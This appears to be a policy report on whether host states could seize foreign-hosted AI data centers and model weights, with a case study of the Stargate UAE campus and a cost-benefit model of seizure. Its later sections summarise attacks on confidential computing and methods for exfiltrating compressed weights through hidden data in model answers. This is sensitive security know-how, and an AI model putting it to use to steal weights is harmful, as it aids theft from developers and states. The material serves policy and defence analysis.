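# Seizure of foreign-hosted AI servers and model weights by host states

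## What a host state could take, and how

AI companies increasingly run their servers in foreign countries. The host state, where the servers are located, has police, courts and an army within reach of the building, while the home state, the country of the company that owns the servers or the AI model on them, normally has none of these nearby. Seizure here means any taking of possession or control by the host state, whether through a court order, an emergency law or armed force. It can extend to the hardware, the models on it, or both. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a host state seizing a frontier AI cluster, a large group of linked servers that trains or runs the most advanced models.

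Suppose a US company runs servers in a friendly country to serve users across the region. Then relations sour or the government changes, and the host state wants the servers and the model weights on them. It need not be hostile to the company to want them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes an episode in which a licensing requirement covered every foreign user of one developer's two most advanced models. The developer could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. A country that relies on such a model to defend its critical infrastructure has a reason to want a copy that nobody abroad can switch off. Many governments already pursue that independence lawfully. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries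 by January 2026.

### Hardware and weights

The racks in the hall hold AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the calculations for training and running AI models. The same machines store files containing the model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. After training, the accelerators use the weights to compute answers to users' questions, a process called inference.

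What the host would find depends on whether the data center is used for training or inference. A training site holds training data and unfinished versions of unreleased models. An inference site holds a complete working copy of every model it serves. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas inference benefits from being close to users because distance adds delay. A company that trains only in its home country may therefore still keep its finished weights in several foreign data centers.

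If a host state seizes a chip, the owner loses it, though a later settlement can send it back, older and worth less. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a much larger processor, is far harder to steal. Model weights are files, so a host could copy them, return every server undamaged, and still have the model. RAND, a US research organization, estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models reach terabytes. At that size, a security team could notice them being copied over a network, but they would still fit on a case of ordinary drives. Once a copy exists, nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models that developers publish deliberately, and Kurosaki makes it about stolen ones, adding that the original system keeps working normally.

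According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it, enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. A host that also takes the servers already has the computing power. It would acquire a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and it could strip out the safeguards. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading closed models less than a year ahead of those that anyone can download, so the host's advantage over a country that took nothing might last only months, unless it could also train the model further. Encryption may leave the host with files that it cannot read, though that protection is harder to maintain if the host holds the hardware for a long time.

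### Ways of taking

A government can get at the servers or the weights by several routes, which differ in how much force they need and in who is running the machines the next morning. In rough order of severity:

- An order to disclose leaves everything where it is. A court, regulator or security service tells the operator, the company that runs the data center day to day, to hand over particular data. Even close allies may have powers of this kind, as Brookings observes.
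- Control through an emergency law leaves ownership alone and moves the decisions. The government tells the company whom to serve, what to switch off or which managers may sign.
- Expropriation takes the property itself, or destroys its value to the owner through other measures. An investment treaty may then let the foreign investor claim compensation from the host before an arbitral tribunal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel has told clients that the risk to data centers is "no longer remote", because governments that now court these projects also face public resistance, strain on electricity and water, and demands for sovereign control of computing.
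- Requisition is a compulsory taking of property, or only of its use, for urgent public or military need, normally against payment. A state at war might want the computing time and have no interest in the title.
- Armed entry puts soldiers or police in the hall. RAND includes military takeover among its 38 ways of reaching model weights. It considers the operation itself not too difficult for a state, but expects enormous cost and significant retaliation.

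Covert copying does not fit on this scale because it needs the least force but may harm the owner most. Somebody with access copies the weights while the operator stays and the service keeps running. RAND lists as methods bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, and small devices that a visitor can plug into a machine. The host has advantages that a foreign intelligence service lacks, since it issues the visas and can search an engineer's laptop at the airport. RAND's estimates leave out most of these advantages because they generally assume a foreign state stealing in secret, but RAND warns that companies have a significantly harder time where intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil.

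Myanmar used several of these methods in 2020 and 2021, although its targets were telecoms companies. In late 2020, officials pressed telecom and internet firms, including Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo, to install equipment that would let the army intercept calls and messages without the firms' help, as Reuters' *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021) reported. On February 1, 2021, the army seized power. Soldiers broke into data centers across the country and cut cables, and at one site they held employees at gunpoint. The ministry then ordered operators to shut down mobile data, citing the country's telecommunications law, according to Verdict. Telenor complied with a shutdown order, explaining that it had to follow local law and protect its staff, according to *Myanmar: Nation-wide Internet shutdown deepens human rights crisis*. Telenor and Ooredoo executives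 who protested were told that their companies could lose their licenses. Telenor soon sold its mobile business there, under what *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) describes as severe pressure on private providers.

Orders worked in Myanmar because the army could back them with force. If a firm refuses an order, an industry source told Reuters, "they can just come in with guns and cut the wires". But the army wanted to shut down communications that night, which is easier to do by force than getting a working system. Soldiers cut wires without knowing what they were for, according to The Japan Times (2021). A government that wants a running AI cluster needs the operator's staff or equally skilled people, so it has a practical reason to prefer orders to force.

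### Hosts, thieves and invaders

A third state could also steal foreign-hosted servers or weights without the host's help. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe how this could happen through colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. By their figures, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. A rival's technician may work inches from the target, and short-term contractors swap servers constantly. Shah and Feldman cite no case of one tenant taking another's weights this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leading model of its time that leaked irreversibly.

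The law on remote theft is unsettled. Kurosaki describes two groups of states. One, which includes France and the 55 members of the African Union, treats any unauthorized access to networks on another state's territory as a breach of sovereignty. The other, which includes most Western states, requires damage, loss of function or interference with government, none of which copying weights causes. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule of sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position. Even the strictest version of the rule would do little for the home state of a company with servers abroad, because it protects the state where the equipment stands. A foreign intrusion into a US company's servers in Malaysia would primarily wrong Malaysia, and the rule does not apply when Malaysia itself is the taker.

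An invading army that occupies territory also controls the data centers there. The host state and the home state would both lose from the capture and would likely be on the same side. The law of armed conflict applies to what the occupying army may do with private property. RAND mentions the military attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine as a precedent for what might happen to data centers if particular models become strategically important.

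### Who has a claim to the hall

A host state's legal power over the building comes from the territorial principle of international law, which lets a state exercise jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, the home state may also give orders to its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Both principles apply when a company runs a data center abroad, so Malaysia can order a US operator in Johor to hand over data while the United States orders it to refuse.

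The overlap gets worse because several companies are often involved. The land, the building and the servers may each have a different owner, a fourth company may operate the servers, and the model may belong to a fifth that has never sent anyone to the site. Each has a different ability to resist. The landlord can let officials in, the operator has the staff and the passwords, and the developer may have only the protection it built into its software. A host state can direct its demand to whichever company is easiest to pressure.

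A single AI computing business can span several countries. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from US-designed chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). When US officials began to suspect it of violating export controls, Commerce Department agents carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police, and Singapore and Malaysia each announced inquiries into where servers and chips had gone. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The US agents had help from local police, which a home state could hardly count on if the host government were itself seizing the servers or model weights.

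In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the operator comes from abroad, using a dataset of 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. In 2024 they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects. They searched by hand where this gave no clear result, and checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the center or provided cloud services from it. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value of $360 billion. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US shares were 27% by number and 56% by value.

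The 48% is a rough figure. Richardson and colleagues used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects publish their chip counts, but construction costs differ between countries. They could not identify the operators for 36% of the value, and the American share would rise from 48% to 84% if all of those operators were American. The data include planned projects, some of which may never open, and stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025. The wording of the search question may also have favored projects with a government interest over ordinary commercial ones.

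The figure also doesn't show who would prevail in a dispute. To measure the home state's reach, Richardson and colleagues add the 54% of world capacity on US soil to the 48% of the remaining 46% that US companies operate, and conclude that Washington may have a legal claim over about 76% of the total. The second part, about 22% of world capacity, matters more for seizure because it is within reach of other governments' police. The same paper says a legal claim becomes control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements, and the host state holds the enforcement power over servers on its territory.

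China faces the same problem on a smaller scale. In the dataset, Chinese firms operated 6% of the projects outside China by number and 1% by value, concentrated in Africa and South Asia. Richardson and colleagues think these figures are too low because so little is public. Shah and Feldman report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are now putting billions of dollars into Southeast Asia. Governments there could enter Chinese data centers as easily as American ones.

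### Four concerns about building abroad

The Brookings Institution published its scoping paper in August 2026 as the first of a series on frontier AI data centers overseas, with funding from Google.org. The paper examines which workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It does not treat foreign hosting as necessarily unacceptable. It sorts the dangers into four categories; outright seizure is not a separate category but involves all four. It leaves the likelihood and ranking of the risks to later papers.

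Compromise covers theft of weights and other intellectual property, sabotage, and hidden access that lets an intruder watch or manipulate an AI system. Brookings worries most about sites that develop frontier models, because they hold so much value in a single facility, and about losses that would speed up rivals, especially China. Jurisdiction means that local law applies, so a government may lawfully compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. Physical vulnerability is the plainest of the four. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026, and no agreement with a host can guarantee that a building will survive a war. The planned Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi would put far more computing capacity in the same region.

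If US companies come to rely on foreign data centers that they cannot quickly replace, the host state gains leverage in any dispute with Washington because it could seize them, even if it never does. The cost of moving also keeps the companies where they are. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but doubts that AI data centers will ever be as concentrated abroad. The comparison also suggests a risk for the home state, which may end up promising to defend the places where its companies have built.

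## The Stargate UAE campus: who controls it and what a seizure would gain

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The full UAE-US AI Campus would have up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. People often confuse it with Stargate UAE, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) due in 2026. The rest of the campus is still only planned. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers do today.

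By August 2026 the builder, Khazna Data Centers, had enclosed two 100 MW halls and was installing equipment in them. One of its executives said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that customers would receive the capacity before the end of the year. Epoch AI's tracking page *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, still showed no working capacity but forecast that both halls would be running by about December 1. The latest satellite image behind that forecast is a year old, and there was no public confirmation in early December that the halls were in use. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the remaining 4 GW will probably go to several sites around the country, some perhaps underground, because of Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March.

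### Who owns and runs what

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project and pays for the buildings. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. A host government normally has to take a data center from someone else, but if the Emirati government wanted OpenAI out of this one, it could start by instructing G42.

OpenAI and Oracle, a US cloud company, are to operate the cluster, according to an Abu Dhabi government statement in Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems. Cisco provides network equipment and "zero-trust" security, which requires users and devices to prove their identity even inside the network. SoftBank, a Japanese investor and partner of OpenAI and Oracle in the wider Stargate venture, also takes part, but its role at the site is unclear.

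Ownership of the servers is less certain. Epoch AI thinks G42 "likely" owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, but it mentions Oracle as a possible buyer. There is no public account of who owns the land or whose engineers will work in the halls. Khazna plans to hand over capacity to customers, which suggests the common arrangement in which the landlord's staff run the power and cooling while the tenant or its contractor runs the servers. If so, the Emirati side could keep the building running without OpenAI but would still need somebody to run the cluster.

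The weights of some OpenAI models are already in the UAE. Business and university customers can ask for their ChatGPT requests to run only on GPUs there, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, and this requires a copy of each model's weights in the country. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2 this way. By late October it offered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by late November the whole GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI does not name the data center it uses. The service was running before Khazna had handed over the Stargate halls, so it probably began in another data center. It is not publicly known whether the weights of OpenAI's most capable models have ever been in the UAE.

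In *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI promises that no person or organization will get access to its models without its direct approval. It also promises a risk evaluation before each new model goes to a site, hardware-backed security, and protection against insiders and physical attack. The paper doesn't explain what OpenAI would do if the host government tried to get access without approval. The risk evaluation may matter most, because it lets OpenAI decide not to send a model to a site if losing a copy would be too dangerous.

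### What Washington asked for

The campus is based on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, an agreement the two governments made in May 2025. The agreement's full text does not appear to be public. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, the UAE commits to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", where diversion means passing chips or computing time to prohibited users. The two governments also agreed to strengthen checks on customers and to reserve the computing power for hyperscalers (the largest US cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

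The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the UAE would pay for American infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE". IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* quotes him and summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the deal allowed imports of up to 500,000 AI chips a year.

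Chip deliveries to G42 were slow. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026. That month a new US export rule let G42 and several US companies bring in AI chips without individual licenses. Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to the earlier shipments.

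All the publicly known terms address leakage to third parties, above all China, and treat the Emirati government as a partner in preventing it. None covers the possibility that the Emirati government seizes the servers itself.

### The argument over hosting in the Gulf

The case against hosting AI servers in the UAE predates Stargate. In late 2024 Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that companies building abroad should expect it to be "significantly harder to adequately secure model weights". Konstantin Pilz, who studies semiconductors, said this was partly because US agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft in another country. He also expected the host to gain a say over safety rules, copyright and who may use the chips. Both men were thinking mainly of theft by China, which the host might fail to prevent or might willingly assist,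 but their argument is stronger if the host itself takes the weights.

The analysts in Just Security argue that the July rule gives the UAE more influence over US AI policy and leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. They also report that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. A host with such ties to the White House might reasonably expect a milder US response if it put pressure on a US company.

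Mohammed Soliman takes the other side in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). He argues that licensed exports keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as it grows, and that setting common standards for those exports now gives emerging markets a reason to choose US technology over Chinese. A country whose ministries, banks and power companies run on Nvidia chips and US software needs updates and replacements for years. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said of the commitment in May 2026, "We are not hedging," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Abu Dhabi has still kept some alternatives. Its AI investment fund, MGX, recently put more money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral.

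Supporters of hosting also think governments can manage the risks by setting conditions. In 2024, Transformer listed options that included security standards as a condition of receiving chips, on-site reviews, regular reporting and commitments from the host government. Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish its requirements so that every partner meets the same standard for physical and network security.

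These measures suit smuggling, because an inspector can count chips and notice that a thousand are missing. If a government decides to take the site, an inspector can do little except report it, and a contract gives the company only a claim to pursue afterwards. The servers' protection then depends on the host expecting to lose more than it gains. The favorable view therefore assumes that the host depends heavily on the United States and will continue to do so.

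### A host's sums for one 100 MW site

A rough calculation shows how large it is. Suppose that a foreign company owns the 35,000 chips at a 100 MW site, and that the host takes them two years after opening and looks three years ahead. Seizure pays if

H + pV > (1 − b)C

where H is the value of the hardware to the host, V the value of the weights if the host can read them, and p the chance that it can. C is the loss that Washington and its companies could impose in return. The last term, b, is the chance that the host would suffer that loss anyway because relations were already breaking down. The base case sets b at zero.

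Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, or $3.8 billion per 100 MW. If two-thirds of that is chips and servers, they cost about $2.5 billion per 100 MW, or some $71,000 for each of 35,000 chips. Spread over a five-year working life, that is $500 million of use a year. If the host seized the chips after two years, three would remain. Without Nvidia's support and the operator's engineers, it would get less from them over time, say a third less each year. The three years would then be worth $500 million, $333 million and $222 million, or about $1.1 billion in all. Selling the chips would bring in less. Two-year-old chips might fetch half their original price, and perhaps half of that again from buyers willing to risk US penalties, or about $0.6 billion. Even $1.1 billion may be high, because it uses Just Security's estimate that 35,000 chips equate to 100 MW. The Middle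 East Institute's figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies that they would fill only 70 MW.

| Item | Assumption | Value to the host over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (H) | The host keeps it running, with declining output | +$1.1 billion |
| Weights (pV) | $0.4 billion if readable, with an even chance of that | +$0.2 billion |
| Chip supply | 100,000 chips a year, each worth 20% of its price more than the best alternative | −$4.3 billion |
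| Software and servicing | Lost support for the country's other US systems | −$1.0 billion |
| Investments in the US | 10% chance of a freeze that costs 1% of $1 trillion a year | −$3.0 billion |
| US military protection | No price assigned | Large loss if withdrawn |

Under these assumptions, the host gains $1.3 billion and loses $8.3 billion. Most of the assumptions are illustrative, but a few have some basis. The value of the weights reflects the cost of developing such a model, which is hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI infers the figure of 100,000 chips a year from reported export agreements. The trillion dollars of UAE investment in the United States is based on the US government's figure of over $1 trillion, which it gave when it issued the July rule, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

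A freeze would stop the UAE from selling or moving its assets, but the UAE would still own them, so the table counts only a small yearly cost. If only a tenth of the trillion were exposed, the total loss would fall to $5.6 billion, still about four times the gain. The exposure may also be growing, because Gulf funds are reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An investor that seized OpenAI's models would lower the value of its own stake.

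US military protection is hard to value in dollars, but for the UAE it may outweigh everything else in the table. The Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The UAE is unlikely to give up its main ally for 35,000 used chips while it faces missile attacks.

The Emirati side would probably gain even less from seizing Stargate UAE. If G42 already owns the chips, the Emirati side would get back computing time it now sells but lose the rent. The weights would be almost the only gain.

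### What would change the answer

Very capable weights could reverse that result. With the other numbers unchanged, V would have to exceed about $14 billion, more than 35 times the figure in the table. A model with ordinary commercial value is worth far less, especially if anyone can download something almost as good within a year. A model might be worth that much if it could find and exploit flaws in an enemy's networks or do the work of a large research institute, or if the host's own defenses depended on it and Washington were about to cut off access. Better encryption would raise the threshold to over $70 billion if it cut the chance of reading the files from one in two to one in ten.

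If the host is sure that a break with Washington will take away the chips, the support and the protection whatever it does, it loses nothing more by taking the servers. In the base case, it would have to be about 85% sure of a break for a seizure to be worthwhile. The more likely a break is, the less the weights need to be worth, and at even odds about $6 billion is enough.

However, a break in relations rarely comes without warning, and OpenAI would see the same signs as the host. The company could delete the weights from its Emirati servers while it still had access. A host planning ahead would also want to move its money out of the United States first, and it could not move a trillion dollars unnoticed. The danger is therefore a sudden break, such as one caused by a coup or by a sanctions decision that surprises both sides.

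A host that secretly copies the weights and leaves the servers alone suffers a loss only if it is caught. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss drops to about $1.7 billion, and copying becomes worthwhile once the weights are worth $3.3 billion. A calculating host would therefore copy the model without seizing the site if the weights were worth between about $3 billion and $14 billion.

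A threat that deters a host from seizing one hall may be too weak to deter it from seizing ten. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to cost $37.9 billion. The same method values the hardware at $10.7 billion to the host, which is more than the $8.3 billion loss. If foreign companies owned all of it, a host that set no value on US protection would gain from seizing it. Washington would presumably respond more harshly to a larger seizure, and the odds of a freeze would only have to rise from one in ten to about one in five for the loss to exceed the gain again.

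### The obsolescing bargain

Students of foreign investment call this kind of shift the obsolescing bargain. The economist Raymond Vernon described it in the early 1970s, mainly using oil and mining companies as examples. Before a mine exists, the host needs the company's money and skill, so it offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the shaft and laid the railway, it can't take them away. Its threat to leave loses force, and the host can ask for higher taxes, then a share of the business, and finally ownership of the mine. The original terms become obsolete because the investor has already delivered what the host wanted.

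AI data centers fit the pattern only partly. A copper mine may produce for decades with equipment that many firms can repair, whereas a cluster loses much of its value within about five years. The host then needs new chips, and nearly all the best ones come from US designers. Each new generation therefore restores some bargaining power to the investor and its home state. If chip progress slowed or Chinese chips became good enough, that power would fade and data centers would fit the pattern more closely.

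The UAE is also paying for much of what cannot be moved at Stargate UAE. G42 is funding the buildings, and state-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centers. The National reports that the plant's financing totals $980 million. Without US chips and tenants, the UAE would be left with empty data halls and a power plant with too few customers. OpenAI is less tied to the site, but it has customers who require processing inside the country, and it may come to rely on the capacity for the wider region. The UAE could use that reliance as leverage without seizing anything, for instance by asking for a larger share of the computing time when a contract comes up for renewal.

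A change in G42's ownership could make the old pattern fit better. Under the July rule, G42's approval lasts 270 days, until about April 2027, after which the company must become a "U.S. company" or apply to stay approved, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42. That would give Washington more oversight of the company, but it would also make the buildings and chips largely American-owned while they remain in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government controls the police.

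## What possession of the servers gives: attacks on confidential computing

In the calculation for the 100 MW site, the host had an even chance of reading the weights. The real chance depends on where the weights are when officials arrive, who holds the keys, and how quickly the owner reacts.

### Where the weights are and who holds the keys

A careful owner stores the weights on the servers' disks only in encrypted form, so the disks are useless without the key, even to a state laboratory. But GPUs cannot calculate with encrypted numbers, so a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. At startup, it passes them through CPU memory into GPU memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs.

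On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read the memory of both the CPU and the GPUs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The CPU sets up a sealed virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software never has. On Nvidia's Blackwell systems, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the sealed area also includes the GPUs, and the hardware encrypts all traffic between the chips.

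Remote attestation lets the distant owner check that the machine is sealed before releasing anything to it. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The GPU and the CPU each send the owner a signed report on their hardware and software. If both reports match what the owner expects, a key server, which can be in the owner's home state, sends the machine the disk's decryption key. The local operator supplies power, cooling and repairs but never holds the key.

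Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing because it adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%. A single server or accelerator that lacks the feature also leaves the whole group unprotected. At a site without confidential computing, a host state that controls the operator can read the weights from a running machine with just an administrator's password.

It is also unclear how well the seal protects the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell chips encrypt this memory, though no cloud company then offered those chips in confidential mode for testing. Jain and colleagues, writing later, say that Hopper and Blackwell chips both store the weights there unencrypted and only control which software may read them. The later account is more convincing, since encrypting that memory would slow every calculation.

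To read the unencrypted data directly, a laboratory would have to open the chip package while the chip was running. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's design does not try to stop such an attack, which is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A state that holds a whole data center could ruin many chips and still have other copies of the model to attack. A GB300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would occupy at least seven of them, and a site with 35,000 could hold up to 5,000 copies of it. Nobody has publicly shown that the attack works on these chips.

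### A few terabytes

The size of a model's weight file is its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1 terabyte at one byte each. Leading developers do not publish their parameter counts, but even five trillion parameters at one byte each would take up only 5 terabytes. A pocket-sized drive can hold 4 terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes to copy.

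Security teams have treated the large size of model weights as an advantage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible", partly because nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone. If an inference site can send out only 100 gigabytes a day, which is plenty for text, a thief would need at least 20 days to get 2 terabytes of weights out.

Compression weakens that defense. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who hides stolen data inside the model's answers to fake accounts. The time needed in days is

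T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model, c the fraction left after compression, E the data sent to each account per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They shrank a small open model about sixteenfold and then retrained it briefly, after which it lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. At that ratio, 2 terabytes become 125 gigabytes, and 20 days become little more than one.

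The formula assumes a remote thief, and Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider who can plug in a USB drive. A host state that holds the building has the same physical access, so a cap on network traffic does not slow it down. Brown and colleagues also tested hidden watermarks in the weights and found that they require few resources and are fairly robust. A watermark could later help an owner prove that a model running in a ministry was its own.

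### What the physical attacks recovered

In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on confidential computing that work for someone who can open the server. Each uses a small device fitted between the CPU and its memory.

| Attack | Protections tested | What the team obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with older DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestation reports | Under $1,000 |
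| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, indirectly, Nvidia's GPU protection, on servers with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys, and signing keys from inside a sealed virtual machine | Under $1,000 |

The attacks were also fast. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that TEE.fail took about 15 minutes. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says leaves no trace. KU Leuven lists data center maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access.

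*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters most for AI servers. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks still rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a false report for any machine. They then used a genuine GPU report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU programs without protection. An owner who relied on those reports would have sent the disk key to a machine that its operator could read. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which made the attack seem practical only for well-funded laboratories.

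None of the three teams extracted model weights from a GPU. They tested Intel and AMD processors, whereas the GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE use Nvidia's Grace CPU. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes rack-wide protection as a feature of the newer Vera Rubin systems, so it is uncertain how much of the hardware in Abu Dhabi could use confidential computing.

In May 2026 another team attacked an older AMD server chip, EPYC Milan, using only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that the attack extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A host state that controlled the operator's administrators could use this kind of attack without sending anyone into the data hall.

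The chipmakers do not dispute the results. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and kept that position after TEE.fail. It told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the memory encryption in its current processors. Intel offers a stronger mode on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

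Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. That advice is reasonable while a trusted company guards the building, but a seizure puts the host state in charge of security. The remedies that Chuang and colleagues describe have the same limit. An owner can refuse keys to any machine outside a known secure site, or approve processors individually, but a seized machine would still pass both checks because the approved processors would still be at the approved site.

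### Neighbors in a shared building

Other tenants and outside technicians can get some of the same access at colocation sites. Shah and Feldman warn that a technician could swap in an altered part that sends data elsewhere, and that flaws in cooling and management systems sometimes let one tenant see into another's machines. Landlords rarely disclose who else rents space on the same floor. A US rule of January 2025 would have required companies to keep weights on servers separate from those holding other customers' data, but it is now effectively dead.

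Jain and colleagues describe three positions from which an intruder could reach the weights: another tenant's server on the same management network, another tenant's GPU on the same high-speed links, or a tap on the connection between a server's CPU and GPU. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a complete model from unencrypted traffic on that last connection alone.

Jain and colleagues propose a defense, CloakLM, that scatters the weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy comes out jumbled. It needs no new hardware and hardly slowed the Llama and Qwen models they tested. It is meant to protect against other users of the same server, and it fails if the attacker controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, as a host state with the operator's help would. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder and do not promise that the weights will stay secret.

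### Security levels

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from the 2024 study in which RAND listed its 38 ways of reaching them. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

- Security Level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- SL3: organized cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- SL4: the routine operations of leading state cyber agencies.
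- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

In 2026, security practice appears to be near the lower end. In a separate study of how to protect companies' research secrets, RAND says that most frontier developers may already be taking the measures it recommends at the lower levels. IAPS, a US policy institute, concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that data centers outside the West will be especially exposed. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching the top level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take years to plan. A data hall designed in 2025 may already have missed the chance to include some of these controls.

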